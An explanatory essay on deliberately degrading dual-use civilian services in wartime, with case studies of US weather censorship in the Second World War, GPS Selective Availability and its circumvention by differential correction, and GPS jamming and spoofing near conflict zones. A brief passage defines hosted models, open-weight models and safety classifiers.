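# Deliberate degradation of civilian technology in conflict zones, and what it implies for limits on AI models

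## What it means to degrade a civilian service in wartime

Armed forces rely on many services that companies and governments built for civilians. A satellite navigation signal can guide a missile as well as a delivery van, and a map that warns drivers of traffic jams can also reveal a column of army trucks. A civilian service that armed forces can also use is called a *dual-use service*. In wartime, its owner may help the enemy by leaving it alone, but switching it off hurts everyone who depends on it, often including troops on the owner's side.

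Providers have often chosen something between full service and a complete shutdown. *Degradation* means deliberately making a service less accurate, less detailed, slower or less available than its provider could make it. *Regional denial* means blocking or degrading a service in one area while letting it work normally elsewhere.

Degrading a service rather than cutting it off is appealing mostly because civilians use it too. Ambulance crews and airline pilots may need it on the same day as the enemy does. Customers who lose a service entirely look for another supplier and may never return, while those whose service gets slightly worse tend to put up with it. A partial limit is also easier to tighten, loosen or defend in public. The risk is that the service stays good enough for the enemy but becomes bad enough to hurt civilians.

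### The forms of degradation

| Form | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added error | Puts a deliberate mistake into the data | Selective Availability, the error that the United States added to the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, until May 2000 |
| Coarser detail | Supplies a blurrier version | Satellite photographs in which a car is a single pixel |
| Delay | Hands data over only when it is old | Weather maps that arrive by post a week late |
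| Removal of one feature | Drops one function and keeps the rest | A road map without live traffic |
| Geofence | Writes a software rule that changes what a device or service does depending on where it is | A drone that refuses to take off beside an airport |
| Whitelist | Keeps a list of approved users or devices and cuts off everything else | Starlink satellite internet in Ukraine, open only to registered terminals |
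| Full shutdown | Turns the service off | A city without mobile internet overnight |

Most of these forms of degradation rely on the enemy needing something civilians can do without. Delaying data relies on timing, since a gunner wants to know where the tanks are now, while a geographer can wait until next month. Added error relies on differences in the precision users need, a geofence on where they are, and a whitelist on who they are. These methods work poorly when both groups need the same thing, such as when a surveyor needs the same accuracy as a bomb. A full shutdown does not separate the groups, so everyone in the area loses the service.

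### Who decides, and where the control sits

The decision to degrade a service can come from a law, a government order, a government request or a company acting alone. The source matters mainly because it determines who can undo the limit. A legislature has to repeal or amend a law, which can take decades, while the office that issued an order can lift it overnight. A request formally leaves the choice with the company, though a company that depends on government licences may not feel very free to refuse. A company that acts alone can reverse its decision at any time and answers mainly to its customers and the press.

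The control can be placed at the source, in the network, or on the user's device. At the source, the provider transmits a worse signal or withholds an image, and users can't recover the missing data by modifying their receivers. In the network, an operator refuses to carry certain traffic, which works only as well as the operator can tell users apart. On the device, software enforces the rule, but the user may be able to remove it. Controls closer to the user are generally easier to defeat.

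Artificial intelligence models differ in the same way. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can change or cut off access. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone with enough computing power can download and run, and the developer cannot control those copies afterwards. A *safety classifier* is a program that checks requests to a model or its answers, and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous.

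### Four questions to ask of a restriction

Direct evidence that a limit hampered the adversary, such as missed targets or cancelled operations caused by it, is rare. Armies keep their losses secret, and the side that imposed the limit has its own reasons to call it a success. Even with honest figures, it would be hard to tell how much the limit contributed, because new weapons arrive, the front moves, and the enemy retrains its crews during the same period. Usually there is no similar stretch of front without the limit for comparison. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as complaints from enemy soldiers, a sharp change on the day the limit began, or the effort the enemy put into replacing what it had lost.

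*Circumvention* means getting a restricted service despite the limit, for example through a third party. A *substitute* is another supplier or technology that gives the restricted user much the same thing. The service's owner can try to prevent circumvention, but usually has no power over a foreign competitor that offers a substitute.

A *collateral effect* is harm or loss to people the restriction did not target. These effects are usually easier to see than the military benefit, because civilians complain openly and someone counts the dead. A restriction with a real but secret benefit will therefore look worse in the available evidence than it was.

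A limit may end because the war ends, because the enemy finds a substitute that makes the limit pointless, or because the harm to civilians becomes unacceptable. Some limits stay in place. The stated reason for lifting a limit is often the closest thing to an official estimate of what it achieved.

### American weather reports, 1941 to 1945

The censorship of weather reports in the United States during the Second World War, well before satellites, is a short case for testing the questions.

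Weather over North America mostly travels from west to east, so forecasts were useful to an enemy at sea. According to Popular Science's *During WWII, the U.S. government censored the weather*, the Office of Censorship, the wartime agency that oversaw press and radio, warned that reports of a few drops of rain at El Paso, high winds in Kansas City and snow in Detroit would let enemy ships predict which parts of the coast would have fog or rough weather a day or two later. So in the days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the Weather Bureau, the civilian agency now called the National Weather Service, withdrew most of what it had published.

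US weather censorship in World War II degraded the public forecast in several ways at once. FOX 26 Houston's *How the attack on Pearl Harbor led to ban on US weather data* (2023) recounts that the five-day forecast was cut to 26 hours, and that wind direction, barometric pressure and the positions of storm centres were removed. The national weather map was mailed a week late to a restricted list. Utilities, transport agencies, city managers and heating companies could still get fuller forecasts in confidence, which amounted to an early whitelist. Geelhart's *Censoring the Weather During World War II*, a history from the government's weather and ocean agency, says newspapers could print routine forecasts only for their own city or for parts of up to four states within 150 miles, and had to replace exact temperatures with phrases like "much cooler". Radio faced the tightest limits, since anyone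 offshore with a receiver could listen. The editors of *The New York Times* complained, "Meteorologically, we are living in the year 1800."

The Weather Bureau cut its own output at the source, and the Army imposed stricter rules on the West Coast. Newspapers and radio stations, the network that carried weather information, followed codes that the Office of Censorship described as voluntary, though Popular Science calls them "diligently policed". Nobody could control the devices people used to measure the weather themselves. Three days after Pearl Harbor, a Seattle shop was already advertising weather instruments, saying that everyone would now have to work out the weather alone.

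Whether any of this hampered German or Japanese commanders is unclear. There is a good argument that it should have, and some evidence that Germany badly wanted weather data from the western side of the Atlantic. On 30 September 1943 the submarine U-537 left Norway with a meteorologist and an automatic weather station, which its crew set up on the remote coast of Labrador, according to Legion Magazine. The station was a substitute in the strict sense, but Germany had also lost reports from Danish and Norwegian stations in the Arctic, some of which had closed while others had come under Allied control. The voyage therefore does not prove that censoring American newspapers did much. The newspaper rules were the weakest part of the scheme, because an agent ashore would have had to get a printed forecast to a submarine in time for it to be useful.

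Civilians found substitutes, mostly poor ones. Censors let almanacs keep printing forecasts, and amateur weather prophets became popular again. A few people also got around the censorship, sometimes by accident. The censors sent Eleanor Roosevelt, the president's wife, a stern letter after her newspaper column mentioned showers and a cloudy sky.

The collateral effects were far more serious. On 16 March 1942, tornadoes struck the area around Memphis, Tennessee. Three hours after the first one touched down, the Memphis radio station WREC was allowed to broadcast only that communities to the south and west urgently needed doctors and nurses. Washington gave permission to tell listeners about the tornadoes at 10:55 p.m., after the outbreak was over.

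The best-known disaster came the next summer, in 1943. Forecasters had no satellites or weather radar and relied on ships' radio reports to track storms at sea, but ships in the Gulf of Mexico were keeping radio silence because of the German submarine threat. On Monday 26 July the Houston papers reported a disturbance off Louisiana and forecast winds of 30 to 40 miles per hour. The head of the Houston weather office asked reporters not to "get the people disturbed by use of the word hurricane". *The 1943 "Surprise" Hurricane*, an account by Fincher and Read on the National Weather Service's site, reports that forecasters first learned how strong the storm was when it began coming ashore near Galveston on Tuesday. Gusts reached 104 miles per hour at Texas City and 132 in the Houston area. Advisories sometimes ran two to three hours late because they had to clear the New Orleans office, and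 the bureau stopped giving out barometer readings as the storm neared Houston.

The official death toll of the July 1943 Texas hurricane is 19. Sumner (1943), in *North Atlantic Hurricanes and Tropical Disturbances of 1943*, the Weather Bureau's review of the season, lists eleven men on the Army engineers' dredge *Galveston*, which struck a jetty and sank, three on the tug *Titan*, and five people ashore. The National Weather Service's *Upper Texas Coast Tropical Cyclones in the 1940s* gives the same total. But US Deadly Events' *1943 — July 27, Hurricane, Southeastern TX coast, USACE dredge Galveston sinks* cites another Weather Bureau article that gives 18, and itself counts 20, including a fourth man from the tug.

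The storm also hurt the war effort that the secrecy was meant to protect. Sumner put the damage at $16.55 million and noted that many plants lost two full days of production. The hurricane wrecked cooling towers at the Humble refinery in Baytown and stopped its output. The refinery was then the Allies' leading producer of aviation fuel. The government then kept news of the storm out of papers beyond Texas and Louisiana so that the enemy would not learn of the lost production.

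Two separate wartime measures restricted weather information, so Popular Science's explanation, that the government cut off access to it, seems too simple. Radio silence, meant to keep submarines from finding ships, deprived forecasters of ships' weather reports. Limits on publication kept the public from learning what forecasters did know, which on the Monday was not much. The storm was also small, and the sun was still shining in downtown Houston at noon on Tuesday as it reached the coast. Lifting the limits on publication would probably have made little difference to the first warning, but reports from ships might have. The *Titan* had put to sea on the Monday, and a sound forecast could well have kept it in port. Managers at a Texas City refinery, who ran the plant through the storm because it was too late to shut down safely, blamed the lack of timely reports, though no warning would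 have saved the cooling towers.

The wartime limits on weather reports were lifted in stages. After the hurricane, a Weather Bureau official promised to publicise every Gulf storm as soon as it was detected. On 12 October 1943, eleven weeks after the landfall, the Office of Censorship lifted many of the limits nationwide. Its director, Byron Price, said their shrinking benefits no longer outweighed the handicaps to farming, aviation and shipping. FOX 26 Houston gives the date as 31 October, perhaps because the Weather Bureau did not resume same-day maps until the start of November.

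Fincher and Read write that the government never again censored storm advisories, and the rules that followed support this at least in part. In 1941 the Weather Bureau had removed wind and pressure from its storm warnings. In the December 1943 edition of its *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters*, the Office of Censorship still asked stations not to mention wind direction or barometric pressure, but it exempted emergency warnings that the Weather Bureau released for broadcast. According to Geelhart, the remaining restrictions lasted until the war ended in 1945.

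## GPS Selective Availability, 1990 to 2000

From 1990 to May 2000, mostly in peacetime, the US Department of Defense deliberately added an error, called Selective Availability, to the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS) worldwide. It wanted to stop enemies from using the signal to guide weapons accurately.

Weeden, a former US Air Force officer who reviewed the presidential decisions on GPS in 2025, found that civilian use was part of the plan by 1973, when a Pentagon memo stipulated that the designers should consider civilian needs. In 1981 the Defense Department announced a policy of civilian access. Many histories nonetheless date civilian GPS to September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace. Two weeks later President Reagan offered GPS to civilian aircraft, and officials kept invoking his promise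 in later arguments over how much civilian users should get.

### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts the time at which its signal left and the orbit it is following. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, to get its distance from the satellite. Distances to three satellites would be enough to fix a position if the receiver's clock were perfect. It never is, so a receiver needs a fourth. For each satellite,

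measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error)

The receiver's clock error is the same in all four equations, so they can be solved for four unknowns (three coordinates and the clock error). The equations do not account for errors in a satellite's clock or reported orbit, so those errors carry over into the computed position. The same error in distance causes a larger position error when the satellites are bunched together in one part of the sky.

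To measure the travel time, the receiver generates its own copy of the satellite's code and shifts it until the two line up. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) compares the two original GPS codes. The civilian coarse/acquisition (C/A) code repeats every thousandth of a second and has about a thousand possible alignments, so a cheap receiver can try them all in a fraction of a second. The military precision (P) code repeats once a week and has about 6 trillion, so a receiver has to know roughly where in the sequence to look. Military receivers usually find out by locking on to the civilian code first. The military also encrypts the P code, which keeps outsiders from using it and makes it very hard to imitate.

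### The deliberate error

The engineers who built GPS expected the civilian code to be accurate to no better than 100 metres. Tests in the 1970s showed 20 to 30 metres, according to *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND study for the White House. That was far better than the Pentagon had meant civilians to have. The discovery led to Selective Availability, which reduced civilian accuracy to roughly what the engineers had predicted.

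The error had two parts. The satellites' clocks varied slightly and unpredictably, which engineers call *dither*, and each satellite broadcast inaccurate data about its orbit. Military receivers held a cryptographic key that let them calculate and subtract the errors.

Porteous and Kaplan put the resulting accuracy at 101.2 metres for civilians and 16.4 metres for the military, while Pace and colleagues give 100 metres and 22 metres. These are official figures, and GPS often did better. *Data From the First Week*, a US government page, compares a day's positions from a fixed receiver in Erlanger, Kentucky, before and after the error ended. It found that 95 per cent of positions fell within 45 metres with the error on and within 6.3 metres with it off. Measurements in the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study for Congress by the research arm of the American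 scientific academies, agree well with these results.

| Signal | Horizontal error | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian, deliberate error on, official figure | 100 m | Pace and colleagues |
| Civilian, deliberate error on, measured in Kentucky | 45 m | *Data From the First Week* |
| Military, official figure | 16.4 m or 22 m | Porteous and Kaplan; Pace and colleagues |
| Civilian with differential correction | 3 to 14 m | Pace and colleagues |
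| Civilian, deliberate error off, measured by 1995 | 5 to 10 m | National Research Council |

### How differential correction removed the error

If a satellite's signal leaves 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) later than its time stamp indicates, every receiver that picks it up overestimates its distance from the satellite by 30 metres, because light travels 30 metres in that time.

*Differential GPS* removes the error by using a reference station, a receiver at a precisely surveyed location. The station's true distance to a satellite might be 21,000,000 metres, while its measured distance is 21,000,030. The station broadcasts a radio correction to subtract 30 metres for that satellite, and a boat 50 kilometres away applies it to its own measurement to remove the error. The method works without a cryptographic key or any information about what caused the error.

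The errors from false orbit data cancel almost as well, because the satellite is in nearly the same direction from the boat and the station. If the satellite is 100 metres from its broadcast position and about 20,000 kilometres away, the resulting errors at two receivers 50 kilometres apart will differ by at most 100 × 50 / 20,000, or a quarter of a metre.

The dither made correcting the signal harder, because a correction went out of date as soon as the clock wandered again. The National Research Council calculated that without the dither, the satellites' clocks were steady enough for a correction to stay accurate to 0.2 metres for about 22 minutes. With it, stations had to send new corrections constantly. Pace and colleagues found that a data link of about 100 bits per second was enough for this, which was easy to provide even in 1995.

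Distance was a more serious limit, because simple corrections worked only within 100 to 200 kilometres of a station. A cruise missile flying at 100 metres could pick up a ground transmitter's signal from only about 40 kilometres away. Networks of stations that relayed their corrections through satellites overcame both limits. Surveyors reached accuracies of a few centimetres by measuring the radio wave itself, which is about 20 centimetres long.

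Differential GPS was a clear case of circumvention, because its users still relied on the American satellites. It often made the civilian signal more accurate than the military one. Russia's satellite system, GLONASS, was a substitute. It added no deliberate error to its civilian signal, but in 1995 it was still incomplete and its funding was in doubt.

### The Gulf War and the missing receivers

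After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States led a coalition that sent troops to a desert with few roads or landmarks. GPS was the best way to avoid getting lost there, but the US Army had too few military receivers. Porteous and Kaplan count only 550 portable ones. The Pentagon rushed to buy commercial models, which could read only the civilian code. Pace and colleagues report that it bought 10,000 from Trimble Navigation and 3,000 from Magellan Systems. Nearly 90 per cent of the GPS receivers in the war were commercial. Some soldiers reportedly asked their parents to post them receivers, which they taped to their Humvees.

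Accounts differ on whether the deliberate error affected these troops. Porteous and Kaplan write that it did, and use the episode to argue that the Pentagon was handicapping its own forces. But the National Research Council's 1995 report states that the National Command Authority (the president or the defence secretary) set the error to zero during the war because military receivers were in short supply. Pace and colleagues also report that the authority turned the error off, to give troops better accuracy from civilian receivers.

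The 1995 accounts are much more likely to be right. They appeared within a few years of the war, in studies written for Congress and the White House by people who had dealt directly with the Pentagon, and both explain why the decision was made. The exact dates are less certain. Spirent's *Selective Availability a bad memory for GPS developers and users*, a blog post by a maker of GPS test equipment, gives August 1990 to July 1991, but neither 1995 study dates the change. AFRC News' *Evolution of GPS*, an official Air Force history, describes the scramble for receivers in detail but does not say whether the error was on during the war.

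The government switched the error off during the largest war the United States fought while the policy was in force, which also improved the signal for Iraq. The president evidently judged that American troops would gain more from accurate GPS than Iraqi troops would. Porteous and Kaplan's point about self-inflicted harm applies better to the years after the war, when the error was back on and American forces still used tens of thousands of civilian receivers.

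### What the error was worth to the armed forces

A US Navy official once described Selective Availability as the difference between dropping a bomb in the stadium and dropping it in the players' huddle. In the best public test of that claim, Pace and colleagues modelled what an enemy could do with each grade of signal. They concluded that the degraded signal was good enough for most of the attacks that worried American planners.

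GPS improved the accuracy of short- and medium-range ballistic missiles, such as the Soviet-designed Scud and North Korea's No Dong 1, by 20 to 25 per cent, which made no appreciable difference to such inaccurate weapons. The degraded signal provided most of that improvement. Much of the remaining error arises when the warhead falls back through the atmosphere, and satellite navigation does not correct it. GPS could make intercontinental missiles significantly more accurate, but the degraded signal was probably enough for that.

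Cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft, were the more serious worry. Without GPS they had to rely on gyroscopes and accelerometers, whose errors build up during flight. The best system of this kind that a developing country could legally buy in 1995 became less accurate than degraded GPS after about two minutes. A much better system, which the United States would not export without a licence, took ten minutes. On longer flights, even degraded GPS helped an enemy a great deal, and removing the error helped only a little more.

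How much that last bit of accuracy mattered depended on the target:

- **Large fixed sites**, such as ports, airfields and warehouses, were vulnerable to missiles using the degraded signal.
- **Moving targets** were safe in either case, because the attacker would not know where to aim.
- **Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons** needed only to land somewhere near their targets, within hundreds of metres for a nuclear warhead.
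- **Small fixed targets** were where the error could matter, and here the study is inconsistent. The discussion of the models concludes that the error would protect a soft target, such as a wooden building, while a missile would need differential GPS to destroy a sturdy industrial plant. The list of findings that closes the study's section on cruise missiles has it the other way round, with the error "quite effective" for hard targets and nearly useless for soft ones.

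Either way, an enemy with differential GPS could hit both kinds of small target. Pace and colleagues thought a hostile state could field such weapons within 12 to 18 months where correction networks existed. They rated the threat from hostile use of GPS as minor for the time being.

Even so, they advised the government to keep the error as an option, and to turn it off only after consulting its allies and demonstrating that it could deny GPS to an enemy by other means. One argument for leaving the error on in peacetime was that if airlines and companies came to depend on a better signal, a president would find it politically hard to degrade the signal again in a crisis.

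The National Research Council looked at much the same evidence and made the opposite recommendation. Its committee judged that relying on Selective Availability "will ultimately fail", because correction stations were spreading so fast. It wanted the government to set the error to zero immediately, keep the power to restore it for three years, and then abolish Selective Availability. It also wanted the military code to stay encrypted, as it had been almost without interruption since 31 January 1994. The two studies disagreed mostly about timing, and neither claimed that the error would remain effective.

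### How the policy ended

By 1995 the US government was funding systems to correct the errors it deliberately added to civilian GPS signals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, wanted GPS to be accurate and dependable enough to guide aircraft, and that year it awarded a $475 million contract for the Wide Area Augmentation System. Reference stations around the country would measure the errors, and satellites above the equator would broadcast corrections to any suitable receiver. The Coast Guard was building its own correction network for ships entering harbour. The Pentagon saw the FAA's system as a threat to national security. Pace and colleagues partly agreed, and advised the United States not to broadcast corrections over such wide areas until it could stop an enemy from using them.

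Congress also pressed the Pentagon. A defence bill barred the defence secretary from using Selective Availability after 1 May 1996, but the ban would lapse once the secretary submitted a plan for developing other ways to deny GPS to hostile forces. The bill's text appears in *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, a document from UNOLS, an association of American oceanographic institutions.

In March 1996, after nearly a year of argument between departments, President Clinton issued the first national policy on GPS, which committed the government to ending the deliberate error within ten years. The military would use that time to develop ways of denying GPS in a chosen area, mainly by jamming, or drowning the signal in radio noise. The policy also created a board chaired jointly by the defence and transportation departments.

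The Pentagon ended the deliberate GPS error in four years instead of ten. Clinton announced on 1 May 2000 that it would stop at midnight, which surprised many officials. He said in a statement quoted in Geography Realm's *U.S. discontinues selective availability of GPS to public* that the defence secretary had recommended the change and that threat assessments supported it. Arthur Money, an assistant defence secretary, told reporters that the department had shown it could block GPS in a threatened area. "We believe this approach is more effective than worldwide degradation", he said.

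The prospect of a European rival probably sped up the decision. The European Union had launched a satellite navigation programme, Galileo, in 1999, and people familiar with the decision have said Washington wanted to make GPS more attractive before Galileo could compete.

Setting the error to zero left the satellites able to degrade the signal, and a later president could have restored the error. In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature. *Selective Availability*, an archived government page, lists the announcements, including one by the transportation secretary to the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air travel.

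### What the error cost civilians

Nobody has measured the full cost. The best-known estimate from the time is a forecast by Michael Dyment of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton for the National Research Council. He expected the market for GPS receivers and systems to reach $42 billion by 2004 with the error in place and $64 billion without it. Porteous and Kaplan date the forecast to 1994, but its date in the council's report is 1 May 1995. The figures are more plausible as totals for the whole decade than as one year's sales, since Clinton put the market at $8 billion in 2000.

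Pace and colleagues doubted that the error made that much difference. They argued that buyers cared more about falling prices than about accuracy, and that users who needed precision could already buy corrections. Companies that sold those corrections profited from the policy. The often-quoted $1.4 trillion that GPS has added to the American economy is an estimate for the whole system from 1984 to 2017, so it doesn't measure the gain from ending the error.

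More recently, Ricanati (2025), in *Valuing Diffuse Global Public Goods from Satellite Constellations*, used airline delays to estimate what passengers gained when the error ended. The data cover about 11 million domestic US flights in 1999 and 2000. For each flight, Ricanati subtracted the departure delay from the arrival delay to find the time lost or made up on the way. Ricanati reasoned that pilots with better GPS could follow their planned routes more closely.

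Delays rise and fall with the seasons, so comparing the months before and after May 2000 would be misleading. Ricanati therefore measured how much delays changed after 2 May in 2000 and subtracted the change over the same dates in 1999, a method called *difference in differences*. The result was a saving of 0.617 minutes, or 37 seconds, per flight. The Department of Transportation valued an air passenger's time at $28.60 an hour, and American airlines carried about 624 million domestic passengers in the following year:

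624 million passengers × 0.617 minutes × $28.60 per hour ≈ $183 million

Ricanati then estimated the savings separately for short and long flights and for the first few months after the change, which raised the total to $268 million. That is more than twice what Congress appropriated for GPS in 2000.

The weak point is the comparison. The error ended across the whole United States at once, so 1999 had to serve as the control group. Anything else that affected delays after May 2000 but not after May 1999, such as unusual weather or changes in airline schedules, is counted as a benefit of GPS. Ricanati used cancelled flights as a rough measure of bad weather and found no major change in how airlines operated between the two years, but that is far from ruling out every other cause.

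The savings also did not grow steadily with distance, as they should have if better navigation was the cause. Flights of up to 2,000 miles saved roughly half a minute whatever their length, and those just above that distance saved nearly three minutes. The estimated saving was 0.43 minutes when Ricanati looked one month either side of the change, grew to 1.69 minutes at three months and then shrank. Ricanati suggests that pilots were learning to use the better signal and that new guidelines later made them more cautious. A difference between the two summers that had nothing to do with GPS would produce much the same pattern.

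Ricanati assumed that all airliners benefited at once, but the data do not show which aircraft had GPS receivers. The published range of $223 million to $334 million reflects only uncertainty about the value of passengers' time, not about whether GPS caused the savings. The $268 million is best taken as a rough idea of what delays as small as 37 seconds add up to across hundreds of millions of passengers.

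### Did the error create GPS's rivals?

Four large systems now offer satellite navigation worldwide: GPS, GLONASS, Galileo and China's BeiDou. India and Japan run regional ones. GLONASS was a Soviet military project, not a response to Selective Availability, but American advisers worried that the deliberate error would encourage other systems. In *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a joint summary for Congress by the National Academy of Public Administration and the National Research Council, the chairmen of the two panels warned that it added to foreign doubts about relying on GPS and to talk of alternatives. The council hoped that ending it might prevent rival systems from being developed.

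Ending Selective Availability did not stop Europe from pursuing Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. Weeden traces the programme to a wish for European independence that went back to the 1980s. Europe had considered both joining GPS and building an international system, but the United States blocked both. The European Union started Galileo in 1999 to control its own navigation and support its space industry, and American attempts to dissuade it only strengthened its support for the project. Galileo's planners proposed putting its protected signal on the same frequencies as a new American military signal, so that the United States could not jam one without jamming the other. A 2004 agreement moved the Galileo signal to different frequencies.

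Europe was therefore bothered by a foreign military's control of the system, and the error was a symptom of that control. Pace and colleagues had recorded in 1995 that foreign users cared more about Pentagon control than about whether the error was on.

Two popular stories give more dramatic explanations for why India and China built their own satellite navigation systems. In the first, the United States refused to give India GPS data in 1999, when Indian troops were fighting Pakistani forces in the mountains around Kargil, in Kashmir. In the second, the United States cut off GPS during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996 and caused Chinese test missiles to go astray.

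Russo (2010), who ran the American government's coordination office for satellite navigation, denied that GPS operators had ever interrupted the civilian service, in wartime or otherwise. Russo had an obvious interest in saying so, but also made an argument that is hard to rebut. Millions of people around the world record GPS signals continuously and would have noticed an interruption. A satellite 20,000 kilometres up is visible from more than a third of the Earth's surface. Switching off the satellites over Kargil or Taiwan would have disrupted ships, aircraft and surveyors across much of Asia.

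That is stronger evidence against a shutdown than against other ways of denying GPS. Russo pointed out that anyone can jam GPS locally, and local jamming in 1996 might have left no trace elsewhere. Even so, a ballistic missile that loses GPS falls back on its gyroscopes and becomes less accurate rather than going astray. In the Kargil case, India may well have asked for access to the encrypted military signal and been turned down. A refusal would have been normal American policy towards a country outside its alliances, and the Indian army would still have had the civilian signal, with the same deliberate error as everyone else.

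The dates only loosely fit these stories. China began work on BeiDou in 1994, two years before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have been the original reason for it, though it may have added urgency. India approved its regional system in 2006, seven years after Kargil. Both governments could have wanted their own satellites even if they had never lost the American signal. The end of Selective Availability gave them no reason to change their minds, because the Pentagon agreed to it only after showing that it could deny GPS in any area it chose.

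## Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation near war zones

In May 2000 the United States ended Selective Availability, the deliberate error it had added to civilian GPS signals. The Pentagon planned instead to block GPS only around a battlefield. Officials explained in *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) that the satellites could only apply the error worldwide, and that the armed forces were developing regional denial "in lieu of global degradation". In practice, regional denial means placing transmitters near the area to overpower or imitate the satellite signals.

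The change also made the method available to other countries. Any army can transmit on the GPS frequency, whereas only the United States could add an error at the satellites. Governments and researchers blame Russia for most of the interference around the Black Sea and the Baltic, and Iran for much of it in the Gulf. Israel has acknowledged disrupting GPS to defend itself. None of these three countries runs GPS or is accountable to its civilian users.

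### How the two methods work

A GPS signal is extremely weak by the time it reaches the ground. *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference* (Clements and Clements, 2025) compares it to a 50-watt light bulb shining 2,000 kilometres away. The signal is fainter than the receiver's background noise, and the receiver can detect it only by matching it against a known code.

*Jamming* drowns out the satellite signal with stronger noise on the same frequency. A jammed receiver loses its position and usually indicates the loss. *Spoofing* sends imitation satellite signals that make the receiver compute a wrong position or time. The receiver appears to work normally, so the crew may not notice.

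A simple spoofer gives every receiver in range the same false position. It sends all its imitation satellite signals from one antenna, so they all reach a given ship with the same delay. A receiver treats any delay common to all the signals as an error in its own clock. Ships 10 and 50 kilometres away therefore compute the same position but different times.

*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) describes dozens of ships off Gaza that abruptly reported being at Queen Alia International Airport in Jordan in the winter of 2024–25. No navigator would believe that position, which suggests the target was not the ships but probably drones, many of which are programmed not to fly near airports, or missiles. In the Black Sea, the false positions mostly moved in circles.

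### Why the military signal moved

An army that jams GPS risks disrupting its own troops' navigation. The original civilian and military codes are both centred on 1575.42 megahertz. Military receivers usually started from the civilian code, so jamming it could keep them from finding the military one.

The newer military signal, M-code, avoids much of this problem. GPS satellites have carried it since 2005. Its power sits mainly in two bands about 10 megahertz either side of the centre, while most of the civilian code's power lies within about 1 megahertz of it. A jammer that covers only the middle blocks civilian receivers but leaves the outer bands usable, and new military receivers can lock on to M-code directly. Galileo's planners had proposed to overlap this signal.

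Separating the signals protects American forces from American jamming, but it does not help civilians in the area, and an enemy can jam the edges of the band as well.

### Why the effects spread so far

Radio waves at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their reach. Raymaker and colleagues use a standard approximation, with heights in metres and distance in kilometres:

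distance ≈ 4.12 × (√transmitter height + √receiver height)

A jammer on a 10-metre mast has a radio line of sight to drones flying at 100 metres within about 54 kilometres, and to airliners at 11,000 metres within about 445 kilometres. A jammer set up against low-flying drones therefore has a line of sight to airliners over an area almost 70 times as large.

Distance weakens jamming but gives limited protection, because the satellite signal is so faint. By the light-bulb comparison, a transmitter 430 kilometres away needs only 50 × (430 / 2,000)², or about 2.3 watts, to match that signal. A jammer has to be several hundred to a few thousand times stronger than the satellites, because receivers are good at picking the satellites' codes out of noise. It therefore needs roughly one to five kilowatts, which a truck-mounted jammer can supply. A spoofer needs to be only somewhat stronger than the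 real signal. These figures are rough, partly because an airliner's body shields its roof antenna from transmitters below.

A transmitter in orbit can reach a much wider area than one on the ground. In *Chasing Lightning*, Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys (2026) examined records from 165 ground stations and found 75 days since 2019 on which a burst of interference hit stations across Europe, Greenland and Canada simultaneously. They traced the bursts to a group of Russian early-warning satellites. Each burst lasted less than ten seconds, so the practical harm was small. Most occurred during working hours on weekdays, which suggests that people triggered them, but it is unknown whether anyone meant to disrupt GPS.

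### Measuring the spread

Three kinds of evidence show where interference occurs, and each has blind spots.

Airliners broadcast their position and the quality of their satellite signal. When many aircraft in one area report poor quality, interference is probably the cause. Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* that disturbances in the upper atmosphere and poor satellite visibility can produce the same reports. The method also needs plenty of air traffic, and Ukraine has had no civilian flights since February 2022.

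Larger ships broadcast their GPS position to avoid collisions. Raymaker and colleagues collected these broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They flagged ships whose reported positions were on land, implied speeds above 60 knots or were more than 5 kilometres from the predicted path, and then looked for areas with many flagged ships at once. They found 31 such areas, 22 with strong evidence of spoofing. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method typically flagged fewer than one ship in a thousand, which suggests that it raises few false alarms. It misses small displacements and most pure jamming, and it cannot identify the transmitter's owner.

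Satellites a few hundred kilometres up can detect jammers on the ground. *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (Shin and Son, 2026) uses data from eight American satellites built to measure ocean winds from reflected GPS signals. Interference raises the background noise in these data. Shin and Son checked their detector at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where flight notices and aircraft reports showed when jamming was under way, and then detected interference over the Middle East. The satellites stay at low latitudes, so they cannot cover the Baltic.

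Kriezis and colleagues note that airlines reported few cases of jamming or spoofing before 2023, though the share of flights affected in Europe had begun to climb in 2022. The problem spread from north-eastern Europe to the Mediterranean. FlightSafety, a pilot-training company, cites an airline-industry estimate that signal losses per 1,000 flights rose 65 per cent from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2024. It also cites an American count of about 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide in June 2025.

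Governments reported to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) that interference around the Baltic had affected almost 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. Raymaker and colleagues found five interference zones in the North Sea and Baltic, which they class as newly identified, although pilots had long been complaining. Kriezis and colleagues list the India–Pakistan border as a hotspot based on aircraft data. India's civil aviation ministry told parliament that crews had reported 465 incidents along that border between November 2023 and February 2025, mostly near Amritsar and Jammu.

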